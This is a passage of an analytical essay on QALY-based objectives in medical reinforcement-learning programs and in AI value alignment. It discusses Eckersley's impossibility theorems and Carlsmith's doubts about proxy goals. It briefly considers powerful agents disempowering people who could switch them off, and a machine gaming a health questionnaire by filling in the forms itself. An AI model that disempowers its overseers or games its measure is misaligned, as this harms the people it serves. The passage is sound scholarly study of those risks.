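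Planning for the worst case in this way protects patients against mistakes about the disease but not against mistakes about what is good for them, because Li and colleagues hold the quality weights fixed. The same distinction applies to programs with more choices. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects among 21 treatments for high blood pressure to maximise discounted QALYs. *Precision Medicine for Hypertension Patients with Type 2 Diabetes via Reinforcement Learning* converts QALYs into money and subtracts the cost of medication, so its program can trade a patient's health against that cost.

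### Objectives for more powerful systems

Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function that ranks every outcome in a single order. He names the QALY as an example of such a function and applies the argument to rigid bureaucracies as well as AI systems. His case rests on theorems from population ethics, including one by Arrhenius that we can illustrate with four populations.

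| Population | People and QALYs each | Total QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million with 80 | 80 million |
| B | 1 million with 81, and 999 million with 0.1 | 180.9 million |
| C | 1 billion with 0.2 | 200 million |
| D | 1 billion with 0.3 | 300 million |

B seems no worse than A, because the original million people are better off and the additional lives are worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because it has a higher total and perfect equality. D is better than C, because everyone has more. These three judgements imply that D is better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. Most people reject it and think A is at least as good as D, so no single ranking can fit all four judgements.

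A QALY total is consistent, since it ranks D above A. The theorem shows that any complete ranking must violate at least one widely held conviction, and whoever chooses the objective also chooses which conviction to violate.

Eckersley considers the reply, which he calls "small-scale evasion", that present systems make changes too small for this to matter. He answers that the same tensions already affect bureaucracies and decision-support software, that chains of decisions can have serious consequences, and that people may not question a program's advice enough. This is convincing for a system that divides money between fertility treatment and care for the old, but much less so for a biopsy threshold, which hardly affects who will exist.

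Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain. A system could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or give a probability that one is better than the other. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in such a cycle must remain unsettled, because if only one did, the others would settle it. If the system uses probabilities, every definite ranking still violates at least one of the four judgements, so the judgements' chances of being wrong must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must have a chance of 25% or more. The system could act when one option is clearly better and otherwise ask a person, although Eckersley admits that no way of handling the doubtful cases is ideal.

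He also conjectures that powerful agents will almost always try to disempower others if they are certain of their objective and it always favours more. He suggests that agents unsure of their objective will do so only if the others threaten a wide range of possible objectives. A QALY total with fixed weights is an objective of the first kind, and a machine that maximised its expected value would also accept reckless gambles. But uncertainty may protect people less than he hopes. A machine unsure whether a year of confinement is worth 0.45 or 0.55 would favour more years on either figure, and people who could switch it off would threaten both possible objectives.

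Such worries rest on the idea that a nearly correct goal becomes worthless if something powerful enough pursues it. Joe Carlsmith sets out the reasoning in an essay on the values of humans and AI systems, but doubts that it is conclusive. Within a familiar range of outcomes, a slightly wrong measure may correlate with true value. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, where the correlation may break down, and the outcome with the highest score may then be no better than one picked at random. Carlsmith objects that anyone making this argument needs to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. He also notes Katja Grace's point that the usual examples, such as a future without consciousness, involve very specific errors.

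How bad it would be to maximise QALYs depends on how health is measured. An outcome with an enormous number of QALYs must contain living people, so it can't be a random arrangement of matter, and if the weights reflect people's real health, those people must be well. They might be confined or drugged, which would be a terrible loss, but many of us would still prefer that to a lifeless universe. If the machine instead maximised recorded answers to a health questionnaire, we could not count on anyone being alive, because it could fill in the forms itself.

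Carlsmith also argues that, without some limit, the reasoning applies to people as well as machines. People's values differ too, so almost anyone's might be ruinous for others if that person had unlimited power. He concludes that the problem has as much to do with the balance of power as with values, though he doesn't think a balance is enough unless some of those with power care about what is good. Health agencies already work within such a balance. Companies can appeal against a recommendation, the public can object to a new table of weights, and ministers can change the price of a QALY, as they did in 2026.
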